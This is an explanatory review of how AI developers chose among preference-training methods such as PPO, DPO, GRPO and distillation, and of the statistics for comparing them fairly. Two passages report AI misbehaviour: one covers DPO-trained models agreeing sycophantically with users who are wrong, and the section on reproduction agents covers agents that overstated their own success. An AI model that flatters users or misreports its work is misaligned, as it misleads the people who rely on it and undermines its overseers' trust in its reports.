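DPO didn't exist until 2023, so OpenAI could not have chosen PPO over it for InstructGPT. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest models, compared with 4.9 for SFT. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) PPO also lowered scores on some public language tests, though mixing in pretraining updates reduced the drop. Llama 2 came out two months after the DPO paper, so Meta's use of PPO isn't strong evidence against DPO either.

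Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. This is useful evidence because few academic groups could run either method on such a large model. But Meta gives no scores or settings with the claim, so readers can't judge how well it had tuned PPO.

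Meta had also changed DPO. In each round, annotators compared answers from the latest models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest pairs, which brings it closer to an online method. The recipe still used a reward model, which picked the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers as SFT examples. Meta left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss because they seemed to make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It also added an SFT loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep their probability from falling. Llama 3's success is therefore evidence for a modified DPO with fresh data, and only indirectly for the original loss on a fixed dataset.

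### How Tülu 3's developers chose

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and published far more about its choices. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares four methods, all trained on UltraFeedback from an early SFT version of the model. One was length-normalized DPO, which divides the change in each answer's log-probability by the answer's length in tokens:

loss = −log σ( β · ( d(a)/|a| − d(b)/|b| ) )

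As with SimPO, dividing by length means that beta has to be much larger than in ordinary DPO to have a similar effect.

| Method | Learning rate, in millionths | Beta | Passes over the data | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
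| PPO | 1.0 | 0.0325 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

The developers chose length-normalized DPO because it was the only method that beat the SFT model. But they tried six configurations of it and only one of ordinary DPO. The six averaged 54.1, below ordinary DPO's 55.2. They also trained the winning run for one pass over the data and the ordinary DPO run for three. At the same learning rate and beta, training length-normalized DPO for one pass instead of three raised its score by 3.9 points, almost twice its final lead over ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO might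 have gained as much from the same change.

The developers found something promising and used their remaining runs to improve it, which was a sensible way to build a model. But their results are weak evidence for comparing loss functions, and the two SimPO runs at a single learning rate are even weaker evidence.

Later tests on the 70-billion-parameter model show how much the best settings depended on the data. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ with one mix of preference data, but 3.2 points lower with the final mix.

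The team compared PPO with DPO again later in development, using the same prompts and up to eight combinations of PPO settings. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 14 times as much machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO). The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledges that more tuning or compute might have put PPO ahead. It had also been using length-normalized DPO to choose its data mixes, which may have favored DPO. The team chose DPO as the more economical option.

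Several members of the Tülu 3 team, including Ivison and Lambert, had reported a few months earlier that PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. Their choice of DPO for Tülu 3's preference tuning doesn't contradict that result, because a team can believe that PPO is slightly better and still prefer to use its compute elsewhere.

The same team did use PPO when a program could check the answers. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model received 10 points for solving a mathematics problem correctly or obeying a checkable instruction, and nothing otherwise. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage took 65 hours on eight processors, compared with 10 hours for the DPO stage. It raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6% but the overall average only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. In the team's tests, adding a reward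 model's scores to the checkable rewards made the results worse. When choosing a method, the team evidently gave the quality of the reward as much weight as the algorithm.

### Preference pairs from weak models

Tülu 3's preference data came from strong models, and having GPT-4o judge the answers cost about $10,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests whether DPO needs good answers, and proposes that the quality gap between the two answers in a pair can matter more than the quality of either one.

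In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model learned to copy the examples. DPO training to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, because it pushed the model in the direction of the difference, toward more headings, far beyond anything in the data.

In one experiment, Tülu 3 8B was trained with DPO after SFT, using preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. No judge checked which answer in each pair was better, and the larger Qwen model was only about as good as the model being trained. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using Tülu 3's original data.

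The choice of pairs still mattered. Across 21 datasets made from pairs of Qwen models, scores rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

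Geng and colleagues also replaced DPO with SimPO on the best weak dataset and searched a grid of up to 32 configurations. SimPO averaged 62.4, one point below DPO. Most of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4% and DPO 36.1%. On the other ten benchmarks, DPO led by only 0.3 points on average, and SimPO was ahead on four of them. Meng and colleagues had found that SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups. This suggests that SimPO's advantage depends on the model and data, but Geng and colleagues had picked this dataset for its results with DPO, which may have favored DPO in the comparison.

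The benchmark average leaves out safety, which got worse. Across six tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to bypass its safety training, the score fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the Qwen pairs and to 87.3 with Tülu 3's data.

#### From the experiment to OLMo 3

The Allen Institute used this approach in OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents DPO mainly as a way to improve reasoning, whereas earlier recipes used it mostly to match human preferences. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) explains that the developers added weak models to the pool that GPT judged, took the worst answer as the rejected one, and included pairs chosen by model size alone.

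The recipe adopted for OLMo 3 differs from the experiment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the recipe's data as 125,000 pairs chosen by model size, 125,000 judged by GPT and 10,000 from longer conversations. In the pairs chosen by model size, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. OLMo 3 is therefore evidence for using a large quality gap between the two answers, but not for using weak preferred answers.

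The same paper found that DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Later reinforcement learning did not undo this side effect. Preference pairs chosen by size increased the rate more than pairs judged by GPT did. A method can therefore pass a developer's tests and still give a released model a fault that those tests didn't measure.

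Geng and Lambert also describe problems they had not expected from the original experiment. Some trained models identified themselves as ChatGPT or Qwen. One SFT model scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it, so the team couldn't choose the best SFT model and then the best DPO data. A developer who adopts DPO chooses it for a particular pipeline, and it may not be the best choice for a different one.

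### GRPO, specialists and distillation

DeepSeek's main recipes use GRPO instead of PPO or DPO. GRPO needs no value model, a large saving for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules to reward answers that a program could check and a reward model to score the rest. The report also measures the benefit of training on data from an early DeepSeek-R1, but it doesn't compare GRPO with PPO or DPO.

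DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the center of the recipe. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with GRPO and no SFT. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes R1-Zero's two rewards, for correct answers and for the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that pretraining mostly on Chinese and English may have caused the mixing. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated SFT and GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the second SFT stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.

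For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained separate specialists with SFT and GRPO in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined more than ten of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the last step on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each next token. If π is the final model, Eᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight, training minimizes

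w₁ · KL(π, E₁) + w₂ · KL(π, E₂) + …

Distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on all the tasks at once. DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the performance loss common with such mixed training, but gives no figures for the comparison. DeepSeek also stopped using ordinary reward models. On tasks without checkable answers, the language model itself judges answers against written criteria, with only a small amount of human labeling.

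Lambert and Timbers trace this kind of recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, released in January 2026. Other developers quickly adopted it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model distilled from seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one distilled from twelve. Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 learn only from the specialists in this step, while MiMo can also use rewards for correct results, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines its specialists through SFT instead, and the published recipe for Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention this kind of distillation.

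Part of the appeal of training specialists separately is organizational, because teams can work in parallel. Lambert and Timbers note this advantage, and also that mixing mathematics, coding and tool use in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, which is the only one of the two points that gives a reason to expect a better model.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has since questioned whether the distillation step needs training. When two specialists started from the same base model, its method calculated the combined weights directly, one layer at a time. The combined model came close to each specialist and was more accurate on average than either. Nobody has shown that this works for ten or more specialists in a model as large as DeepSeek-V4, but it is a reason not to assume that a popular step is necessary.

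### From "widely used" to "better"

Adoption by a developer is some evidence that a method works. A developer that picks a bad method wastes an expensive training run and may release a worse product, so it has a strong reason to test carefully. Developers can also test at scales that academic groups can't afford, and with the full mixture of chat, coding and safety data. Meta's report that DPO beat PPO on very large models therefore deserves some weight, even without the scores.

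Developers choose a whole recipe under a budget. Tülu 3's team preferred DPO partly because it was cheap, DeepSeek dropped the value model to save resources, and Meta altered the DPO loss to keep training stable. Existing code matters too, since a team with a working DPO pipeline would need to expect a large gain to replace it. These are good reasons to use a method, but they don't show that it would produce the better model if cost didn't matter.

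Developers also learn from one another, which makes a popular method look better tested than it is. Suppose two methods are equally likely to be better at the start, and a developer's own test identifies the better one 70% of the time. If five developers test independently and all pick the same method, the odds that it is better are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If one developer tests and the other four copy the result, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

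Real recipes fall somewhere between these cases. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 all use DPO followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence for DPO. They come from the same institute and share some researchers, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports reusing some of Tülu 3's prompts. Solar Open 2's developers describe their distillation as a departure from the recipes of DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi, so they had clearly studied those recipes first.

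The documented recipes are also a skewed sample, because they come mostly from developers that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train. Lambert and Timbers say that in 2024, when developers with open recipes were settling on DPO, those with closed recipes used many stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A count of published reports from that year would therefore overstate the share of leading models trained with DPO.

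Developers never settled whether DPO or PPO is better for learning from human preferences. Many open developers adopted DPO in 2024, largely because of its lower cost. In the one detailed comparison among these reports, DPO and an untuned PPO performed about equally well. Developers then turned to mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers, where GRPO became the usual choice. GRPO is closer to PPO than to DPO, but its success doesn't show that PPO is better on preference data, because GRPO, unlike PPO, has no value model and its best-known results came from rewards that a program can verify. OLMo 3 still uses DPO as a middle stage, mainly to improve reasoning.

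## Pooled analyses, shared harnesses and reporting rules

Counting the developers that use a method overstates the evidence for it when some of them copied the others. Researchers can weigh the evidence more carefully by combining scores from published experiments. In medicine, a meta-analysis pools the results of many trials into one estimate with a margin of error. The same calculation works for training methods, but it needs studies with independent errors, which are scarce.

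### Why counting papers misleads

Two tests of three DPO variants on GSM8K's school mathematics problems produced opposite results. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method's settings separately, using preference data made by corrupting digits. Li's comparison of 20 losses used untuned settings and pairs of model-generated solutions.

| Method | Accuracy, *PORT* | Lead over DPO | Accuracy, Li | Lead over DPO |
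|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | – | 49.8% | – |
| IPO | 56.4% | −2.5 | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| KTO | 54.6% | −4.3 | 50.5% | +0.7 |
| ORPO | 55.4% | −3.5 | 53.9% | +4.1 |

Counting papers by which method came out ahead gives DPO one win and each variant one win. KTO's 0.7-point lead in Li's study then counts as much as DPO's 4.3-point lead in *PORT*, regardless of how precise either estimate is.

Counting only statistically significant results can be even worse. Suppose a method is better, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting the lead. With ten such studies, the chance that most of them find a significant lead is 5%. With 30 studies, it is below 1%, so adding studies makes the count more likely to give the wrong answer.

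### Pooling PPO's leads over DPO

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies. If study i finds a lead of yᵢ with a standard error of sᵢ, and every study is estimating the same true lead, its weight is 1/sᵢ². Training methods probably don't have a single true lead, since the gap between two methods depends on the model, the data and the judge. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true leads vary around an average with a standard deviation of τ, and uses the weight

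1 / ( sᵢ² + τ² )

Researchers estimate τ from how much more the results vary than would be expected from their standard errors. The pooled lead is the weighted average of the yᵢ.

For example, suppose a precise study finds a lead of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.5, and a noisy one finds a lead of 4 points with a standard error of 2. With τ at zero, the pooled lead is 0.7 points. With τ at 2, it is 1.7 points, because the precise study is then weaker evidence about results with other models and data. This adjustment is right if the true leads differ between studies, but it gives more influence to small studies, which are often the least reliable.

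Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, and PPO led by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points. Their comparison has no standard errors, so the simplest option is to weight the five leads equally. They have a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51, which makes the standard error of the mean 0.51/√5, or 0.227. With only five results, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction:

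0.68 ± 2.78 · 0.227 = 0.05 to 1.31

Taken literally, this means PPO has a small average advantage on datasets like these. For a single new dataset, the corresponding interval is −0.9 to 2.2, so DPO could easily do better on it.

The result also depends heavily on one dataset. Without Chatbot Arena, the interval for the average runs from −0.2 to 1.3. PPO's whole lead on Chatbot Arena comes from safety, where DPO did very badly. In the other five categories, PPO trailed DPO by an average of 0.9 points.

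A bigger problem is that all five results come from one laboratory, which used the same starting model, code and tests throughout and kept each method's settings fixed. If the DPO settings were poor for that model, all five leads are too large. The interval doesn't account for this error because it is calculated from the differences among the five results, and an error they share doesn't add to those differences.

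If moving to another laboratory and starting model typically shifted PPO's lead by a point in either direction, the 95% interval would run from about −1.3 to 2.7. A shift of that size is plausible. When some of the same researchers later developed Tülu 3, their best early PPO run scored 0.3 points above ordinary DPO but 1.8 below the best length-normalized DPO run.

Adding other groups' results would help, but the groups used different scales. Xu and colleagues measured the share of programming problems solved within five tries, while Rafailov and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues measured win rates. A statistician can convert win rates to log-odds and pool them, but there is no natural way to combine win rates with an average over eleven benchmarks.

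There seems to be no formal meta-analysis of these methods. A search of arXiv found only surveys, benchmarks and individual studies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes new runs of several DPO variants on four models, but its setup largely follows that of Meng and colleagues. A pooled analysis that treated the two sets of results as independent would count the effects of any quirk in that setup twice.

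### Comparing two methods through DPO

Two new methods rarely appear in the same paper, but most papers include DPO. Researchers can't safely compare raw scores from different papers, because the data alone can move them by several points. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on five preference datasets, keeping all the training settings fixed. The model's average score over 14 tests ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, depending on the dataset. A code dataset gave the worst result of the five for Llama but not for Qwen 2.5 7B, so researchers also can't correct the scores by adding a fixed amount for each dataset.

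An indirect comparison uses each method's lead over DPO instead:

lead of A over B = (lead of A over DPO) − (lead of B over DPO)

If the two leads come from different papers and have standard errors s₁ and s₂, their difference has a standard error of √(s₁² + s₂²). The subtraction removes the effect of a better model or dataset, as long as the improvement helps DPO and the other method equally.

*PORT* and Li's study show what happens when that condition fails. Both papers tested ORPO and IPO, so the direct comparison can serve as a check.

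| Source of ORPO's score | Source of IPO's score | ORPO's lead over IPO |
|---|---|---|
| *PORT* | *PORT* | −1.0 |
| Li | Li | +1.5 |
| Li | *PORT* | +6.6 |
| *PORT* | Li | −6.1 |

In direct comparisons, ORPO and IPO score within two points of each other. In indirect comparisons, either method can look more than six points better, depending on which paper each score comes from. DPO was the best of the four methods in *PORT* and the worst in Li's study, perhaps because the data or tuning differed. Such differences cancel out when both scores come from the same paper, but remain in comparisons across papers.

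#### Publication bias

Researchers also tend to publish papers about a new method only when it wins. Suppose each study measures the new method's lead with a standard error of one point, and researchers publish only if that lead is significantly above zero.

| True lead over DPO | Share of studies published | Average published lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 |

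A method with no advantage and one with a two-point advantage look nearly the same in published results. Pooling more papers doesn't help, because selective reporting has affected all of them.

In an indirect comparison, the exaggerations partly cancel if both papers overstate their method's lead by the same amount, but not if one study is noisier. With a standard error of two points instead of one, a worthless method would have an average published lead of 4.7 points, so the noisier experiment would appear to have found the better method. Inventors distort the results in the same direction when they try more tuning settings for their own method than for DPO.

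Statisticians look for publication bias by plotting each study's result against its standard error. If small studies report larger leads than big ones, selective publication is a likely reason. This check is often impossible for preference training because many papers report a single run of each method. Better evidence may come from comparisons in which the researchers had no stake, such as the scores for DPO and IPO in a paper that introduces a third method. The researchers may have tuned both baselines badly, but they had little reason to favor either.

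### What shared software standardizes

A shared harness would remove some of the differences that make pooling hard. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how developers had tested popular reasoning models, and found seven software packages as well as custom code. Some developers averaged scores over 64 answers to each question, while others used only one answer.

Four widely used or recent packages cover different parts of an experiment.

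| Software | Use | What it fixes | What researchers still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Tests with known answers | Questions, prompt formats and scoring code | Number of worked examples, matching rule |
| JudgeArena | Tests with an LLM judge | Instructions and record keeping | Judge, its prompt, order of the answers |
| TRL | Training | Code for the losses and the training loop | Starting model, data and hyperparameters |
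| oxRL | Training and testing | Code for 51 methods apart from their losses | Hyperparameters |

The choices in the last column can matter more than the ones the software fixes. Mahadik and colleagues used TRL for all their training, but their DPO models still differed by about 295 Elo points depending on the learning rate and beta. Li used lm-evaluation-harness for every model size, but put eight worked examples in the prompt for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models and none for the smallest models. The prompt could therefore explain part of the difference between the smallest models and the larger ones. The matching rule can have an even larger effect, as it did for Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

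*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard in one program. By default, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the program converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability of winning, σ(0.3 · gap). An answer that scores 8 against one that scores 6 counts as 65% of a win. The original tests use other prompts and judges, so JudgeArena scores are not comparable with those on the published leaderboards.

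JudgeArena stores the command, settings and software versions with every result. It also runs open-weight judges, which other researchers can keep using, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed judge. These features make a result easier to repeat, but not more accurate. The researchers measured agreement between judges and human voters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Seven judges with default settings scored between 0.11 and 0.17. The task was hard because the test compared 20 closely matched models, and the researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they relabeled 200 comparisons.

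### When everyone has the same bug

Laboratories that write their own code make different mistakes, and some of those mistakes average out over many studies. Shared software gives every study the same mistakes. If each study's error has a variance of 1, the average of ten independent studies has a variance of 0.1. If half of the error variance comes from software they share, the average has a variance of

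0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

The ten studies then provide less evidence than two independent studies would, but their results will agree unusually closely. Because of that agreement, a random-effects analysis would make the pooled estimate look more precise than it is.

A bug in shared code distorts a comparison most when it affects only one side. The DeepSpeed bug weakened only the SFT baselines. If it had weakened the mixed methods too, the methods might still have ranked in the correct order.

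oxRL also trains with DeepSpeed and splits each batch into eight parts, which is the situation in which that bug dropped gradients. It uses a different DeepSpeed mode from the ones that the published fixes repaired. But its own seed bug affected several methods at once because they shared the code. Li warns that other groups that train on several processors have probably made the same mistake.

Repeating the most important evaluations in a second program is an easy safeguard. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for two models on AIME 2024, keeping the hardware, settings and seeds the same. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 26.6% in both lighteval and evalchemy, while s1.1 scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. The gap between the models was therefore 4.4 points in lighteval and 8.9 in evalchemy. With three seeds and 30 questions, chance may explain some of this difference,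 but a researcher who used only one program would have no warning that the gap was uncertain.

### Seeds and corrections for many comparisons

Repeating runs with several seeds is the most common recommendation. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least ten runs for small tests such as AIME, but even ten leave a lot of noise. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two models' average scores over ten runs each has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true gap must be about 6 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

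Those ten seeds only change how a finished model samples its answers. To measure how much scores vary between training runs, researchers have to train the model again. For example, after Li fixed the seed bug, two DPO runs with the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

Testing many methods also makes false alarms more likely. If 19 variants are all exactly as good as DPO, 19 independent tests with a 5% chance of a false alarm each have about a 62% chance of producing at least one. Without the strict Bonferroni correction that Li used, ORPO and another variant, DPOP (p = 0.019), would have counted as significant improvements.

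The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it aims to limit the share of false discoveries among the significant results, rather than the chance of even one. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the second smallest with 2 · 0.05/19, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Both corrections give the same answer for Li's p-values: SimPO's deficit is the only significant difference. The choice of correction therefore does not explain the lack of clear winners in that study.

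Li could have detected smaller leads over DPO by dividing the same 100 runs differently. Li compared every variant with the same five DPO runs, so an unlucky DPO average would make all 19 variants look better. With 24 DPO runs and four of each variant, the standard error of each comparison would fall from about 1.4 points to 1.2.

### Results as a function of tuning effort

Reporting only the best score hides how many settings the researchers tried. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed reporting the score that a researcher could expect after each number of tries. Suppose a team has tested N random configurations and sorted their scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_N. The expected best score after n random draws from these results is

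v₁ · (1/N)ⁿ + v₂ · ( (2/N)ⁿ − (1/N)ⁿ ) + … + v_N · ( 1 − ((N−1)/N)ⁿ )

Each term is a score multiplied by the chance that it is the highest one drawn. The method requires only the scores that teams often leave out of their papers, so it needs no new training.

Tülu 3, for example, reports average benchmark scores from an early comparison of ordinary and length-normalized DPO. The six length-normalized configurations scored 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1 and 57.3. The only run of ordinary DPO scored 55.2.

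| Tries | Expected best score, length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1 |
| 2 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 56.3 |
| 6 | 56.9 |

With a single try, length-normalized DPO would be expected to score about a point below the ordinary DPO run, but with two or more tries it would be expected to win. Ordinary DPO was run only once, so nobody knows how much it would have gained from a second try.

The formula assumes that the configurations are random draws from a range that the team set in advance. Tülu 3's developers probably chose some of their configurations after seeing earlier results, so the table is only a rough guide. A team that already knows where the good settings are can also choose a narrow range around them, which makes its method look easy to tune.

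With a fixed compute budget, running more seeds also means testing fewer configurations. Sixteen configurations with five seeds each take 80 training runs per method. Li ran more seeds, while Mahadik and colleagues tested more configurations. A sensible compromise is to search with one seed, then repeat the best few configurations with new seeds.

### Earlier reforms in other fields

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to play games or control robots, had similar problems before language-model researchers took up its algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

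It is unclear how much this warning changed. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 review in which Agarwal and colleagues examined more than 16 prominent papers and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. But some of those papers were up to six years old, so they came before the warning and can't show whether researchers heeded it. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that reliable comparisons of reinforcement-learning methods may need too much computation.

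Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network, is a closer parallel to the DPO variants. Li recounts that Lucic and colleagues tested GAN variants under controlled conditions in 2018 and found that most did no better than the original. Li sees the same pattern in preference training. The comparison is suggestive, but Lucic and colleagues searched over hyperparameters, while Li left each variant at fixed settings. No later review seems to show whether GAN researchers began to tune their baselines better.

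### Places to publish a refutation

Reporting rules help with new papers, but someone still has to correct the old ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that machine-learning conferences have no good way to do this. Conferences have no standing editors who can attach a correction or force a retraction, and authors rarely withdraw a paper. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their arguments.

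In one of their examples, a researcher found that the inventors of a new optimizer had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher reported this only on Twitter because a paper about it would have earned little credit.

Another example affects preference training directly. OpenAI's researchers had used a formula for how far best-of-n sampling drifts from the original model, measured as a KL divergence:

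log n − (n − 1)/n

Others then used the formula to study how models overoptimize a reward. Later work showed that it gives only an upper limit on how far a model drifts. For example, a model that can write only one answer doesn't drift, whatever n is, but the formula gives 1.2 for n = 8. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no study that has checked whether the error changes the original results.

One proposal is to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track to the major conferences, with the same standing as other papers. Researchers whose paper is criticized could take part in the review. The track would cover experiments that fail to reproduce and correct results that come with a misleading interpretation. The proposal relies partly on anecdotes, as its authors acknowledge, so it is weak evidence of how common serious errors are.

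Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal at NeurIPS in 2025. No major conference seems to have created a track with that name, but NeurIPS has added a related one for 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, long a separate event, an official track on an experimental basis. The track accepts successful, partial and failed reproductions. The call doesn't mention the proposal, so the two may be unconnected.

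The new track is narrower than the proposed one. A paper must be mainly about reproducibility and concern work published since 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept it first. The date limit excludes re-runs of the original DPO experiments from 2023 and of the main PPO and SimPO comparisons from 2024. NeurIPS will present the first papers in Sydney between December 6 and 13, 2026.

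### AI agents that re-run papers

Reproducing papers takes a lot of skilled work. In a long effort cited in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. AI agents can now do much of this work, and in 2026 several groups measured how well they do it.

The largest attempt was Hugging Face's public challenge *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which asked coding agents to help reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference. Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. The agents reproduced 266 papers in full. One confirmed problem was a loss function that differed between a paper's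 theory and its code, which is a serious error when the loss is the new idea.

The agents' verdicts were not always reliable. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and when people checked the supposed refutations, some were wrong. The 23% is therefore more useful as a list of papers to examine than as an estimate of how many are wrong.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, set a tolerance, and gave each agent enough computing time. Four agents tried every paper once. The researchers used a separate language model to check the logs and outputs instead of relying on the agents' reports.

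| What the original authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The agents' reports of their own success were unreliable. They reported 128 successes, but the checker confirmed only 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27 confirmed. Human graders mostly agreed with the checker.

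These rates probably understate what agents can do, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to limit costs. Unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their available computing time, so a lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. These failures are hard to interpret because the cause could have been the agent, the seed, the hardware or an error in the paper, and nobody repeated the experiments by hand to find out. For seven papers, the released files listed a different setting from the one in the text, so even the correct procedure was uncertain.

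Agents do better at replication when the original analysis involves less chance. A regression on a fixed dataset, for example, should give the same result every time, unlike training a new language model. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) had agents reproduce social-science results without the original code. Between 75% and 91% of the estimated effects had the right sign, and the strongest models matched more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly after rounding. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tries to improve agents by training them on 310 replication tasks, each of which involves recreating a missing figure from a machine-learning or science paper.

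Settling disputes about training methods requires a different target from the one Salunkhe and colleagues gave their agents, which was a single published score, usually the new method's. An agent could reproduce that score without ever running the baseline, but the errors behind false claims of progress have often been in the baseline, as when the DeepSpeed bug lowered SFT scores.

For such papers, the target should be the difference between the two methods when each has the same tuning budget. Measuring this takes far more computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded any experiment that needed more than 96 hours on an H100 processor, and a single DPO run with Mahadik and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took about 105 hours.
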